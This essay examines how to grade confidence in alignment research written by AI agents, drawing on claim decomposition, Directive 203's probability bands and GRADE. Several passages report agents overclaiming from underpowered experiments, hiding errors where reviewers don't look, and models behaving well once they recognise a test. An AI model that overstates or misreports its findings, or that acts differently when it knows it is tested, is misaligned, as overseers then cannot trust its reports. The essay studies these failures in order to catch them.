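# Grading confidence in alignment research findings produced by AI agents

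## What a confidence grade has to do in AI-run alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Its products include training methods that reduce lying and flattery, tests that expose bad behaviour, and tools for reading a model's internal workings. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI agents, which are language models that run code and use tools over many steps, now do a growing share. An automated researcher is an agent that plans experiments, runs them and writes up the results with little human help.

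Someone has to decide how much to believe an AI agent's write-up, usually without having watched the work. A confidence grade is a short, standard statement attached to a claim to help with this decision.

### What automated researchers do in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI staff still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention.

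OpenAI estimates that by October its agents were finishing 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which reports these numbers, adds that researchers had also changed what they delegated, so a better choice of tasks may explain part of the rise. The same article cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind that figure.

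Those numbers cover AI research in general. For alignment, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an early stage of automation in which agents train models to do better on alignment measures, build test environments and monitor other models for misbehaviour. People choose the targets and combine many findings into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely a model is to be safe.

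Agents do much worse when nobody has defined the task for them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model usage to answer the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers outright. One of their complaints was that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had run experiments too small to detect an effect, found none, and presented the absence as a substantive finding. AI reviewers had raised many of the same problems during the work, and the agents had responded by adding caveats.

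The sample was only two papers, the graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and the study's main model, Claude Opus 4.8, already has successors. The detail about the caveats still matters for grading. A write-up can be full of hedges and still draw the wrong conclusion, so a grader cannot treat the number of hedges as a sign of care. *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) found a related weakness in agents, which could not reliably locate reward hacks, where a system raises its score by a shortcut instead of doing the task.

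### Four things a reader may want to know

An automated researcher might write, "Our training method reduces deception in language models, cutting the rate of deceptive answers from 40% to 22%." A reader may want to know four things about this claim.

- Provenance: did a real run, on the stated data and with the stated metric, produce the 40% and the 22%?
- Probability: how likely is the claim to be true?
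- Quality of evidence: how solid is the basis for that probability, and how easily would one more good experiment shift it?
- Reach: which models, situations and behaviours does the claim cover?

Suppose the logs confirm that a model gave deceptive answers to 160 of 400 test questions before the training and 88 after it. Luck in the choice of questions does not explain the drop, since 18 points is more than five times the standard error of about 3.2 points. But the agent trained the model only once, so the result is weak evidence about the method, as opposed to this one trained model. A second training run from a different random starting point would give a somewhat different model, and testing the first model on 400 questions cannot show how different.

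The claim that the method lowers deception on this benchmark may still be quite probable, say 85%, because similar methods have usually worked. So a claim can be probable even when the evidence for it is thin. Evidence can also be excellent when the probability is only 50%, as when a model has refused a certain request in half of ten thousand trials and we want to predict whether it will refuse next time.

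The sentence's worst flaw is its scope. The agent tested one small model on one set of questions, but "language models" also includes systems many times larger that work for hours with tools. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a similar case, in which a method that scored highly on small models produced a gain within the noise on a production model.

A single score, such as "confidence: 7 out of 10", combines doubts about provenance, the amount of evidence and the breadth of the claim, even though each has a different remedy. Someone who doubts the provenance should check the logs. If the evidence is thin, more training runs are needed. If the claim is too broad, it needs tests on other models or, with less work, narrower wording.

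Calibration is the match between an author's stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. If a well-calibrated agent gives 80% to each of fifty claims, about forty of them should hold up. Judging calibration takes many claims, because one false claim rated at 80% shows very little about the agent that made it.

Overclaiming is asserting something stronger or broader than the evidence supports. An agent overclaims if it writes "proves" when the data only suggest a result, or "language models" when it tested only one. The statement is still an overclaim if it later turns out to be true, because the agent didn't have enough evidence when it made the claim. A reader can therefore check for overclaiming immediately by comparing the claim with the evidence, but can't check calibration until someone determines whether the claims are true.

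### Why alignment makes grading harder

A weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day, but a developer has no similarly safe way to test the alignment claim people care about most, that a powerful model will do no serious harm once it is in use. To check that claim the same way, the developer would have to release a possibly dangerous model into situations where it could do great damage and see whether it did.

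Researchers therefore measure alignment proxies, which are measurable stand-ins, such as benchmark scores, for how a deployed model would behave. Bowkis and colleagues' examples include honesty tests, signals from inside the model, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and trials of a technique on weaker, safer models. Someone must then judge how much the proxy reveals about the deployed model. Research on capabilities, or what a model can do, mostly avoids this step because what developers want to improve is usually easy to measure.

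Bowkis and colleagues use a scale from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, which runs from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones, to show where such judgement enters. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

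Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People easily recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, though hardly anyone could specify exactly what makes a photograph contain one. A hard-to-supervise fuzzy task is one on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If reviewers tend to err in the same direction, adding more of them does not average the error away. Two of the paper's leading examples are inferring from proxies how a model will behave in deployment and combining findings whose errors are correlated.

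Work that looks precise also involves fuzzy judgements. An agent doing automated red-teaming has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read each transcript and how to present the outcome. The arithmetic behind "the model misbehaved in 3% of 2,000 conversations" is simple, but the result depends on somebody's view of what counts as misbehaviour. A grader has to check that view too, which is harder than checking the arithmetic.

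Other sciences can tolerate poor judgement because later work corrects it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until they gave it up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The delay did no great harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

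All of this also applies to human researchers. The paper then gives reasons why agents' errors may be harder to spot than people's.

Developers train agents partly on human approval, which teaches them to produce work that looks right to a human judge. When a task is hard to supervise, work that looks right can still be wrong. Training can remove the mistakes that reviewers notice, leaving the remaining ones concentrated where reviewers do not look.

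Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. In the paper's example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming, the covert pursuit of hidden goals. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check file names. Agents can also produce far more research than people can, and reviewers in a hurry miss more errors. In the future, solutions for AI systems more capable than people may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to make the same errors.

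The paper argues from how agents work and gives illustrations, but it does not count the errors that reviewers missed in agents' work and in comparable human work. It also acknowledges that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. The point about training seems the strongest, because it follows from methods already in use and applies most to the judgements that are hardest to check. The point about arguments beyond human understanding is still a forecast, since Wen and colleagues report that their agents' ideas remained understandable and took far less time to verify than people would have needed to propose them.

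Human researchers typically leave failed attempts out of their papers, but Wen and colleagues point out that agents record every one by default. Someone grading an agent's report could therefore have more to inspect than a journal reviewer does, but this material often isn't released. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, mostly in computing, and found that 83% came with public code but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that a reader would need to reproduce a run.

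### Where success is measurable

Some alignment work is easier to judge. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that public benchmarks already exist for several common failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). A remedy can then be judged by a test fixed in advance rather than by a reviewer's impression. They accept the argument of Bowkis and colleagues for hard-to-supervise work, but hold that work with such tests is comparatively safe to automate. In presenting the study, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" but says researchers can quantify the common failures.

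This is an exception that a grading scheme should use. If the agent had no access to a benchmark at any point during the work, a grader can determine with little judgement whether a method raised the score on it. But Chen and colleagues also say that their evaluations are "only proxies for deployment misalignment", and that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They add that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. A measurable criterion makes the claim about the benchmark crisp but doesn't make the claim about the deployed model any less fuzzy. Readers who see both claims in one sentence will easily assume that the second is as certain as the first, and a grade has to prevent that.

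### What already exists

A December 2026 search of preprints found no published standard for grading confidence in alignment findings written by AI agents, but it did find several related works.

The closest existing framework is in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), which proposes a ladder of claims for AI-driven science and specifies the wording that the evidence permits at each rung. On the lowest rung, an author may write only that the AI "proposed a possible mechanism or candidate", and must show that the idea is plausible and fits the literature. The criteria for judging support are how directly the test bears on the claim, whether the evidence is independent of the system that generated the claim, whether the result reproduces, the size of the effect, whether the design identifies a cause, how well the result carries over to other settings, and what counts against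 the claim. The paper compares its framework to evidence grading in medicine and leaves each field to set its own thresholds, which nobody appears to have done for alignment.

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sorts evidence into three levels by provenance. "Reported" evidence appears only in the write-up. "Artifact-observed" evidence has code, logs or raw results behind it that the evaluator can open. "Independently reproduced" evidence requires the evaluator to rerun the work. A system's report that it has reproduced its own result counts only as artifact-observed, which is a sensible rule for any automated researcher.

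*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) offers a scale for rating how well scientists oversaw an AI's part in a data analysis, but explicitly excludes the accuracy of the results. The survey by Ding and colleagues ends with a reporting checklist for research agents in computing generally. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026) prompts an agent to rate psychiatric imaging studies on the criteria of GRADE, the system that medicine uses to rate evidence. An agent can evidently be prompted to fill in such a form, but that is little evidence of whether its ratings are right.

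Alignment research can also borrow from two established grading systems. Intelligence services state the probability of a judgement in words with fixed numerical ranges, and separately rate confidence in its basis as high, moderate or low. In the deception example, this would separate the 85% from the thinness of the evidence. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates the certainty of a whole body of evidence on one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. One reason to lower a GRADE rating is indirectness, which means that the studies measured something other than what the reader cares about. This is nearly always true of studies that use an alignment proxy. Neither system has a routine for tracing a reported figure back to the computer run that produced it, so provenance needs a separate check.

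## Splitting a report into claims that can be graded

One sentence in a research report can combine a measurement, a guess about other models and a hope about real use, and no single grade fits all three. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes an automated fact-checking model that tended to mark unsplit, multi-part claims as supported when the evidence covered only some of the parts.

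### An invented example

Suppose an automated researcher has been looking for training methods that make models lie less. (The example and all its numbers are invented.) Its report concludes, "Our method makes language models more honest." The record behind that sentence contains four facts:

- The agent trained one model, once. The model has 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which makes it small by current standards.
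- On benchmark A, the lying rate fell from 40% to 28%, with 500 separate prompts before training and 500 after. The drop is 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 18.
- On benchmark B, the rate fell from 35% to 32%, with 300 prompts before and 300 after. The drop is 3 points, with an interval of about -5 to 11.
- The method was the best of 40 that the agent tried, which probably flatters its score.

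A 95% interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, allowing for luck in the choice of prompts. The interval for benchmark B includes both zero and an 11-point drop, which is nearly as large as the drop on A, so the result doesn't show whether the method worked on B.

The agent's sentence generalizes from one small model to "language models", as the earlier deception example did. "Makes" also suggests that the effect will happen again, and "honest" covers far more than answers to two sets of test prompts.

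### The procedure

A grader can split the report in five steps, and so can the agent before submitting it.

1. List the claims, including any that the title or summary only implies.
2. Mark each one as an observation, an assumption or an inference.
3. State its scope: which model, data, metric and conditions it covers.
4. Write down a result that would show it to be false.
5. Name the next stronger claim, and state that the report does not make it.

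A grader should start the list with the claims that readers will remember, then add whatever those claims depend on. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, recommends in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) that a machine learning paper make one to three specific claims, because readers rarely take away more than a few sentences.

Each claim also needs its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had a language model judge the rumours. Splitting clearly improved the model's verdicts only when each small claim came with the passages that human annotators had picked out for it. When every small claim came with all the evidence instead, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. Leaving a small claim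 undecided did less damage to the overall verdict than labelling it wrongly, so a grader who cannot settle a claim should mark it unresolved instead of guessing.

### Observation, assumption or inference

An observation is something anyone could confirm from the record without running a new experiment, such as the 140 lies in 500 answers on benchmark A after training. An assumption is something the argument needs but the agent did not test. An inference is a conclusion that goes beyond the record. Intelligence analysts follow a similar rule, which separates information from assumptions and judgements.

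Inferences need a separate grade because they fail more often. Kosmos is an AI system that analyses datasets, reads papers and writes reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three of the system's reports and asked scientists to check them without seeing its code or sources. The scientists confirmed 85.5% of the statements from data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. That last figure is 11 of 19 statements, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and the system is a year old. Still, a reader who applied the overall accuracy of 79.4% to every statement would have trusted the interpretations too much.

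The labels only work if the agent interprets them as intended. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had three AI tools review 102 articles that mention a European weather pattern. They prompted the tools to label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles, but did not define the last label. Two of the tools wrote their own definitions, and both expert reviewers found the labels unclear.

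*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) uses a simpler format that would also suit alignment reports. The agent may interpret results only inside marked blocks, and it must cite a figure, a table or the dataset for every descriptive claim outside them.

Assumptions are the hardest of the three to find, because reports often leave them out. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting them from an AI-written report and the log of the agent's queries. The prompt sorts them into choices the report states, settings that appear only in the log, choices the analysis required but nobody specified, and decisions that remain unknown. It also requires an exact quotation as evidence for each choice.

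In the honesty example, the grader might be able to check in the log whether the agent used the same instructions and sampling settings before and after training. If so, this becomes an observation instead of an assumption. The grader would probably still have to assume that the benchmark's scorer can tell a lie from an honest mistake. If it can't, a training run that only taught the model more facts would look like a gain in honesty. All the claims about lying depend on this assumption, so the grader should list it once and attach it to each of them.

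### Scope and a way to be wrong

The scope has to describe what the agent ran, which may differ from what it planned. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a case in which an AI system proposed an addition to an existing model but built a replacement for it. The resulting score doesn't measure the addition. They consider a change of plan harmless if the agent updates its conclusion and its description of the method to match.

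A claim's scope also covers which part of a method is credited with a result. Wang and colleagues' own system designed a memory for AI agents that raised a question-answering score from 0.306 to 0.391 while using 64% less text per question. They lacked tests that removed some of the components individually, so they credit the gain to the complete memory system and not to any particular part.

To write down what would show a claim false, the author has to include a number. "The method reduces lying on other benchmarks" has no clear failure condition, since a defender can always point to a benchmark that nobody has tried. "On at least three of five named benchmarks, lying falls by 5 points or more" is false if lying falls by that much on only two. Whoever will use the result should set the threshold before the test, at the smallest improvement that would change a decision.

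The test must also be large enough to show whether the claim is true. With 300 prompts before training and 300 after, benchmark B cannot distinguish a 5-point drop from no drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 35% to 30%, the agent would need about 1,400 prompts each time.

### Licensed claims and paired non-claims

The idea of naming the stronger claim comes from Hongmin Li's framework in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*. Li calls a claim "licensed" when the evidence meets the standard that a field sets for claims of that kind. An author may assert a licensed claim but may have to withdraw it when better evidence arrives, because a licence does not guarantee truth.

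A claim in this framework has four parts: a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary that marks where it applies, and a status such as "possible", "supported" or "demonstrated". The claim-evidence gap compares what the claim needs with what the evidence provides:

gap = support the claim requires − support the evidence provides

A positive gap means that the author is overclaiming, and Li calls this gap "epistemic debt". The author can close it by collecting more evidence, or by weakening the claim, narrowing its boundary, lowering its status or revising the hypothesis. In the honesty example, the agent could train several larger models to justify the words "language models", or replace those words with "one 2-billion-parameter model".

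The subtraction requires a common numerical scale, and Li offers the result only as a diagnostic. The underlying comparison is between two profiles with separate entries for properties such as effect size and independence, so a large effect does not necessarily make up for the lack of an independent test.

Vague caution doesn't satisfy the framework either. Its calibration step considers every weaker version of the original claim and looks for the strongest one that the evidence supports. An agent that concluded only that "honesty training may deserve further study" would be withholding a result it had obtained.

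Li applies the same standard to implied claims. If the agent described benchmark A accurately in the body of its report but titled the report "Training honest language models", the title would fail even though each sentence in the body would pass.

A paired non-claim is a stronger statement that the evidence does not support, printed beside the licensed claim, which it does support. One of Li's examples is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic materials that was widely credited with discovering 43 new ones. After a published correction, Li's licensed claim is that A-Lab demonstrated an automated way to propose, make and characterise target compounds. The non-claim is that the compounds were new, which would take further checks and an independent review to establish.

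The framework is conceptual and untested. Li presents no new experimental data, and the paper's simulation uses numbers chosen for illustration. It is not yet known whether printing a non-claim stops readers from assuming the stronger claim.

Instructions alone may also not be enough to stop an agent from claiming more than its evidence supports. Al Kalbani and colleagues told three tools to finish with a ledger listing each claim, its supporting and contradicting sources, the strength of the evidence and the remaining uncertainty. They also forbade the tools to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. When asked where the literature agreed, all three still expressed more confidence than the literature supported, and one wrote of "absolute consensus". The study covered only one topic and had two reviewers, but it suggests that someone other than the agent should check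 the completed list of claims.

### The honesty sentence as five claims

The agent's sentence splits into the following claims.

| Claim | Kind and basis | What would show it false | Stronger claim not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This run.** In the one recorded run, the model lied on 28% of 500 benchmark A prompts after training, against 40% of 500 before. | Observation, from the log | A recount of the logged answers gives different rates | A new run would show a similar drop |
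| **A rerun.** Over five new training runs of the same model with different random seeds, lying on new benchmark A prompts falls by at least 5 points on average. | Inference, from one run | The average fall is under 5 points | The method works on other benchmarks |
| **Other benchmarks.** In the same model, lying falls by at least 5 points on three or more of five other benchmarks named in advance, including B. | Inference, from A and an unclear result on B | Fewer than three benchmarks show a fall that large | The method works on larger models |
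| **Larger models.** In a named 70-billion-parameter model, the method lowers lying on benchmark A by at least 5 points. | Inference, with no run on any larger model | The fall in that model is under 5 points | The method works on every larger model, or outside tests |
| **Deployment.** In random samples of 10,000 real conversations, a model trained with the method tells at least a fifth fewer lies than the same model without it. | Inference, with no data from real use | Reviewers who don't know which model wrote each reply find a smaller reduction | The model is honest even where reviewers cannot detect a lie |

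Claims further down the table are more important but have less evidence behind them. Each needs its own grade, because one can be true when another is false. For example, the method might work on benchmark A in a larger model but have no effect on other benchmarks at any size.

The first claim resembles what Nanda calls an existence proof, which needs only one trustworthy example. Choosing the best of 40 methods does not undermine it, because the counts are the same regardless of why the agent ran that method. The original sentence is a systematic claim, and one example cannot show that something generally happens.

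Even the deployment claim relies on a proxy, because reviewers can count only the lies they notice. The question it leaves open matters most for safety, and no sample of conversations would settle it.

### Showing the kind of support

The table gives the basis for each claim in a few words. Luke Muehlhauser (2017) explains this practice more fully in "Reasoning Transparency", a guide for the grant-maker then called the Open Philanthropy Project. The guide starts from a reader's question, "How should I update my view in response to this?", and recommends that writers help answer it by stating how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it.

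Muehlhauser lists many kinds of support, including careful study of research the writer is qualified to assess, a quick skim of research the writer can barely assess, expert opinion, a simple argument that seems robust, and a vague impression from reading. A short phrase can show which kind the writer has. In one of the guide's examples, the writer says that a sleep-measuring device agrees well with the standard laboratory method, but opens with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". In another, the writer discloses spending less than an hour on a review.

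An automated researcher could do the same with phrases such as "counted from the log of one run", "inferred from two similar papers, of which I read only the abstracts" or "not tested". It should also disclose how it reached the claim, which for the honesty report means mentioning the 39 other methods. Nanda adds that authors should track which results they got before forming a claim and which they got after, since a confirmed prediction is more impressive than an explanation fitted to known results.

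Muehlhauser's advice comes from experience, not from a test of whether readers form better beliefs. It also depends on honest disclosure. An agent can write "I checked the log" without having done so, and a grader has to verify such statements against the record.

The guide's most thorough example is a charity review with 125 endnotes, which Muehlhauser thinks is more than most analysts should attempt. An agent can write that many notes with little effort, but a person still has to read them. This makes it more important to follow another of the guide's recommendations, which is to identify early on the few considerations that the conclusion depends on.

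### Claims too vague or too small

"The method shows promise for improving honesty" is too vague to grade because no experimental result would contradict it. "Lying falls substantially in most settings" has the same fault until someone defines "substantially" and lists the settings. To keep the report readable, an agent can use a plain sentence in its summary and attach the exact version. Muehlhauser does this when he describes one list of research reviews as "fairly complete" in the main text, then explains in a footnote that he is 70% confident he missed fewer than five reviews of a specified kind.

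The opposite mistake is to split a report into claims too small to matter. An agent could list "the model has 2 billion parameters", "benchmark A used 500 prompts before training", "the rate before training was 40%" and dozens more like them. Nearly all would be true, so a grader who averaged over the list would score the report above 95% even if its one important conclusion was false.

Small fragments can also lose the context that makes them checkable. "Lying fell by 12 points" can't be verified without knowing which model and benchmark were used. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), another fact-checking study, traces this problem to methods that force every claim into six fixed slots, such as who, what and when, and so break short claims into underspecified pieces. It concludes that neither very fine nor very coarse claims are ideal.

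Rules that only penalise errors encourage agents to make small, safe claims. Al Kalbani and colleagues' prompt penalised unsupported claims in several ways but never rewarded a justified interpretation. The resulting reviews were largely accurate, but the experts found little insight in them.

A claim should be split if one part could be true while another is false. It should be merged into a larger claim or left ungraded if no one would act differently were it false. Under these rules, the honesty sentence yields five claims, and the number of prompts becomes part of the evidence for them.

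## Stating probability and confidence as intelligence analysts do

Each of the five claims in the honesty report still needs a probability and some account of how solid its basis is. Intelligence analysts have argued for more than sixty years about how to express both. US agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which defines seven grades of likelihood and separates them from confidence levels. The grades have done fairly well in tests, but the confidence levels have caused problems from the start. An automated researcher that adopted those levels unchanged would have the same problems.

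### From "serious possibility" to a table of odds

In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' joint judgement on a major question, called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the wording, recalls that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from about 20% to 80%.

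Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to fix the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached a number to each, but decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt began with the numbers and had five grades:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
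- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

They reserved "possible" for events that an analyst could neither rule out nor put odds on, and banned modifiers in front of it. Readers who saw "possible" on its own would know to plan for something whose likelihood nobody could estimate.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would ignore the definitions. Kent conceded the second point but wrote, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it."

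Kent also noticed that the table's terms "improbable" and "unlikely" make a 30% chance of something important sound like something to dismiss, when it is highly significant. An agent that found a 30% chance that a model was hiding its goals could follow the table exactly, call this "unlikely", and reassure its readers far too much.

### A trial of percentages

In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the US military, tried having its analysts give, in selected reports, a percentage for the chance that a judgement was right and a letter (A, B or C) for their confidence in the source material. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes the trial. Its title comes from General Samuel Wilson, who took charge of the agency in May 1976 and thought analysts should be able to match the precision of weather forecasters.

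The agency asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all major judgements in one series of reports. It did so until at least August 1977, and probably for another two years.

Only 17% of readers replied, so the survey may mostly reflect people with strong views. But the complaint about the letters is understandable. A reader can act differently on a 90% chance than on a 60% chance, but can't tell from a "B" for the sources whether to wait, ask for more evidence or discount the percentage.

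Marchio found no document that explains why the practice ended, but identified several likely causes. The officials who had pushed for it left. Other readers seemed content with words, and some analysts worried that a percentage would make a hunch look precise. One analyst who wrote these reports blamed too little training and the agency's failure to consistently track which judgements had proved accurate. Automated researchers can easily avoid that last problem, because software can log every probability when the agent states it.

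### The Iraq estimate

The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq used "we assess" and "we judge" to introduce its conclusions that the country had resumed making chemical weapons and had an active biological weapons programme. Searchers did not find the weapons after the 2003 invasion. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) points out that verbs like "assess" and "judge" tell a reader little except that the judgement is uncertain and probably true.

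The estimate also used confidence levels without explaining them, according to a National Intelligence University paper written around 2019. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, released the paper in 2024.

The case that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons relied on circumstantial evidence, which analysts interpreted in light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) cites Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion.

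In 2004, Congress required reviews of how well intelligence reports expressed uncertainty or confidence. In 2005, a commission on the failure found that analysts had not adequately stated the basis for their most critical judgements, or the assumptions behind them. The first version of Directive 203 came out in 2007, and the 2015 version introduced the seven bands.

### What Directive 203 requires

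ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the formal title of the directive, offers two sets of words for the same seven ranges.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
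| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly encourages analysts to use terms from only one set. If they mix the two, they must add a note that the terms indicate the same assessment of probability.

The table doesn't cover chances below 1% or above 99%. This is a serious gap for alignment work, where a developer may need to know whether a model will do something disastrous in one conversation in a thousand or one in a million. An agent has to give these chances as numbers.

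The directive also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Suppose an agent writes, "We have low confidence that the fall in lying is very likely to recur." A reader can't tell whether the agent expects the fall to recur. Under the rule, the agent would write, "The fall in lying is very likely to recur in new training runs. We have low confidence in this judgement because we trained the model only once."

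Besides a probability and a confidence level, the directive requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including their age, completeness, possible bias and the chance of deliberate deception. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to summarise which sources matter most to the main judgements. In alignment research, the counterpart of a deceptive informant is a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, so an agent should say what it did to make its tests hard to recognise.

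Analysts should separate information from assumptions and judgements. They should also state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap in the information, and explain what follows if it is wrong. In the honesty report, one such assumption is that the benchmark's scorer can distinguish lies from mistakes.

Under the directive, analysts should also give plausible alternative explanations, especially when uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have severe effects. They should name indicators, which are observations that would change the judgement or the likelihood of an alternative. In the honesty example, one alternative is that the model learned more facts. An agent could name an indicator for it in advance, such as a similar improvement on factual questions that give the model no reason to lie.

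Finally, a report should explain how its main judgements differ from those in earlier reports, and analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. The second rule matters for agents because an agent could protect its record by giving probabilities only for claims it is unlikely to get wrong.

ODNI has amended the directive twice since 2015. One amendment, which cites an August 2022 memorandum, concerns the official who handles complaints about biased analysis. A later one requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year. Neither changed the bands or the rule about separate sentences. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included Directive 203 under the same title in July 2026, but the list gives only titles, so it would not show a change in the text.

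### The UK yardstick

The British government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment maintains a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. It also has seven grades: remote chance (up to about 5%), highly unlikely (10–20%), unlikely (25–35%), realistic possibility (40–50%), likely or probable (55–75%), highly likely (80–90%) and almost certain (95% or more).

The British scale leaves gaps between its grades, so an analyst whose estimate is 78% has to move it up or down to find a term for it. Neighbouring American bands share a boundary, which means an estimate of exactly 80% can be called either "likely" or "very likely". Kent would have disliked the British term "realistic possibility" because it puts an adjective before "possibility", a word he wanted to protect.

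The two scales also give different meanings to the same words. "Unlikely" can mean a probability as high as 45% in an American report, but only as high as about 35% in a British one. An AI agent has probably read thousands of documents that use each scale, and many more that use neither, so its instructions should specify which scale to use.

### What readers make of the words

A published scale helps only if readers use it. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay in 1964, reports a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

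Misunderstood probability phrases have affected real decisions. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success. Their written advice to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". Its author expected readers to understand "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

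Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, examined how such misreadings affected Canadian intelligence forecasts. The forecasts were highly accurate when scored by the probabilities the analysts intended, but lost a substantial part of this accuracy when readers applied their own interpretations of the words. Mandel and Irwin recommend including numbers in forecasts, as the Defense Intelligence Agency did in the 1970s.

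### How much accuracy the bands lose

Even a reader who knows the scale loses some information, because "likely" could mean 56% or 79%. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers gave numerical probabilities for events in world politics. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its band, so that 78% became 67.5%. They compared the error before and after rounding on 380 questions, using a score based on the squared distance between each probability and the outcome.

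| Rounding | Increase in error, all forecasters | Increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three equal bands, as with confidence levels | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two equal bands, as with "we assess" | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their errors were already small, so a modest absolute loss of accuracy was a large percentage loss. Equal bands hurt them most at the extremes, because they lower a forecast of 99% to about 93%. Directive 203 avoids most of this loss by using narrow bands at both ends.

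A computer did the rounding in this test, so nobody knows whether the forecasters would have done better or worse choosing words themselves. The questions also closed an average of 76 days after the forecasts, sooner than many judgements about AI will resolve.

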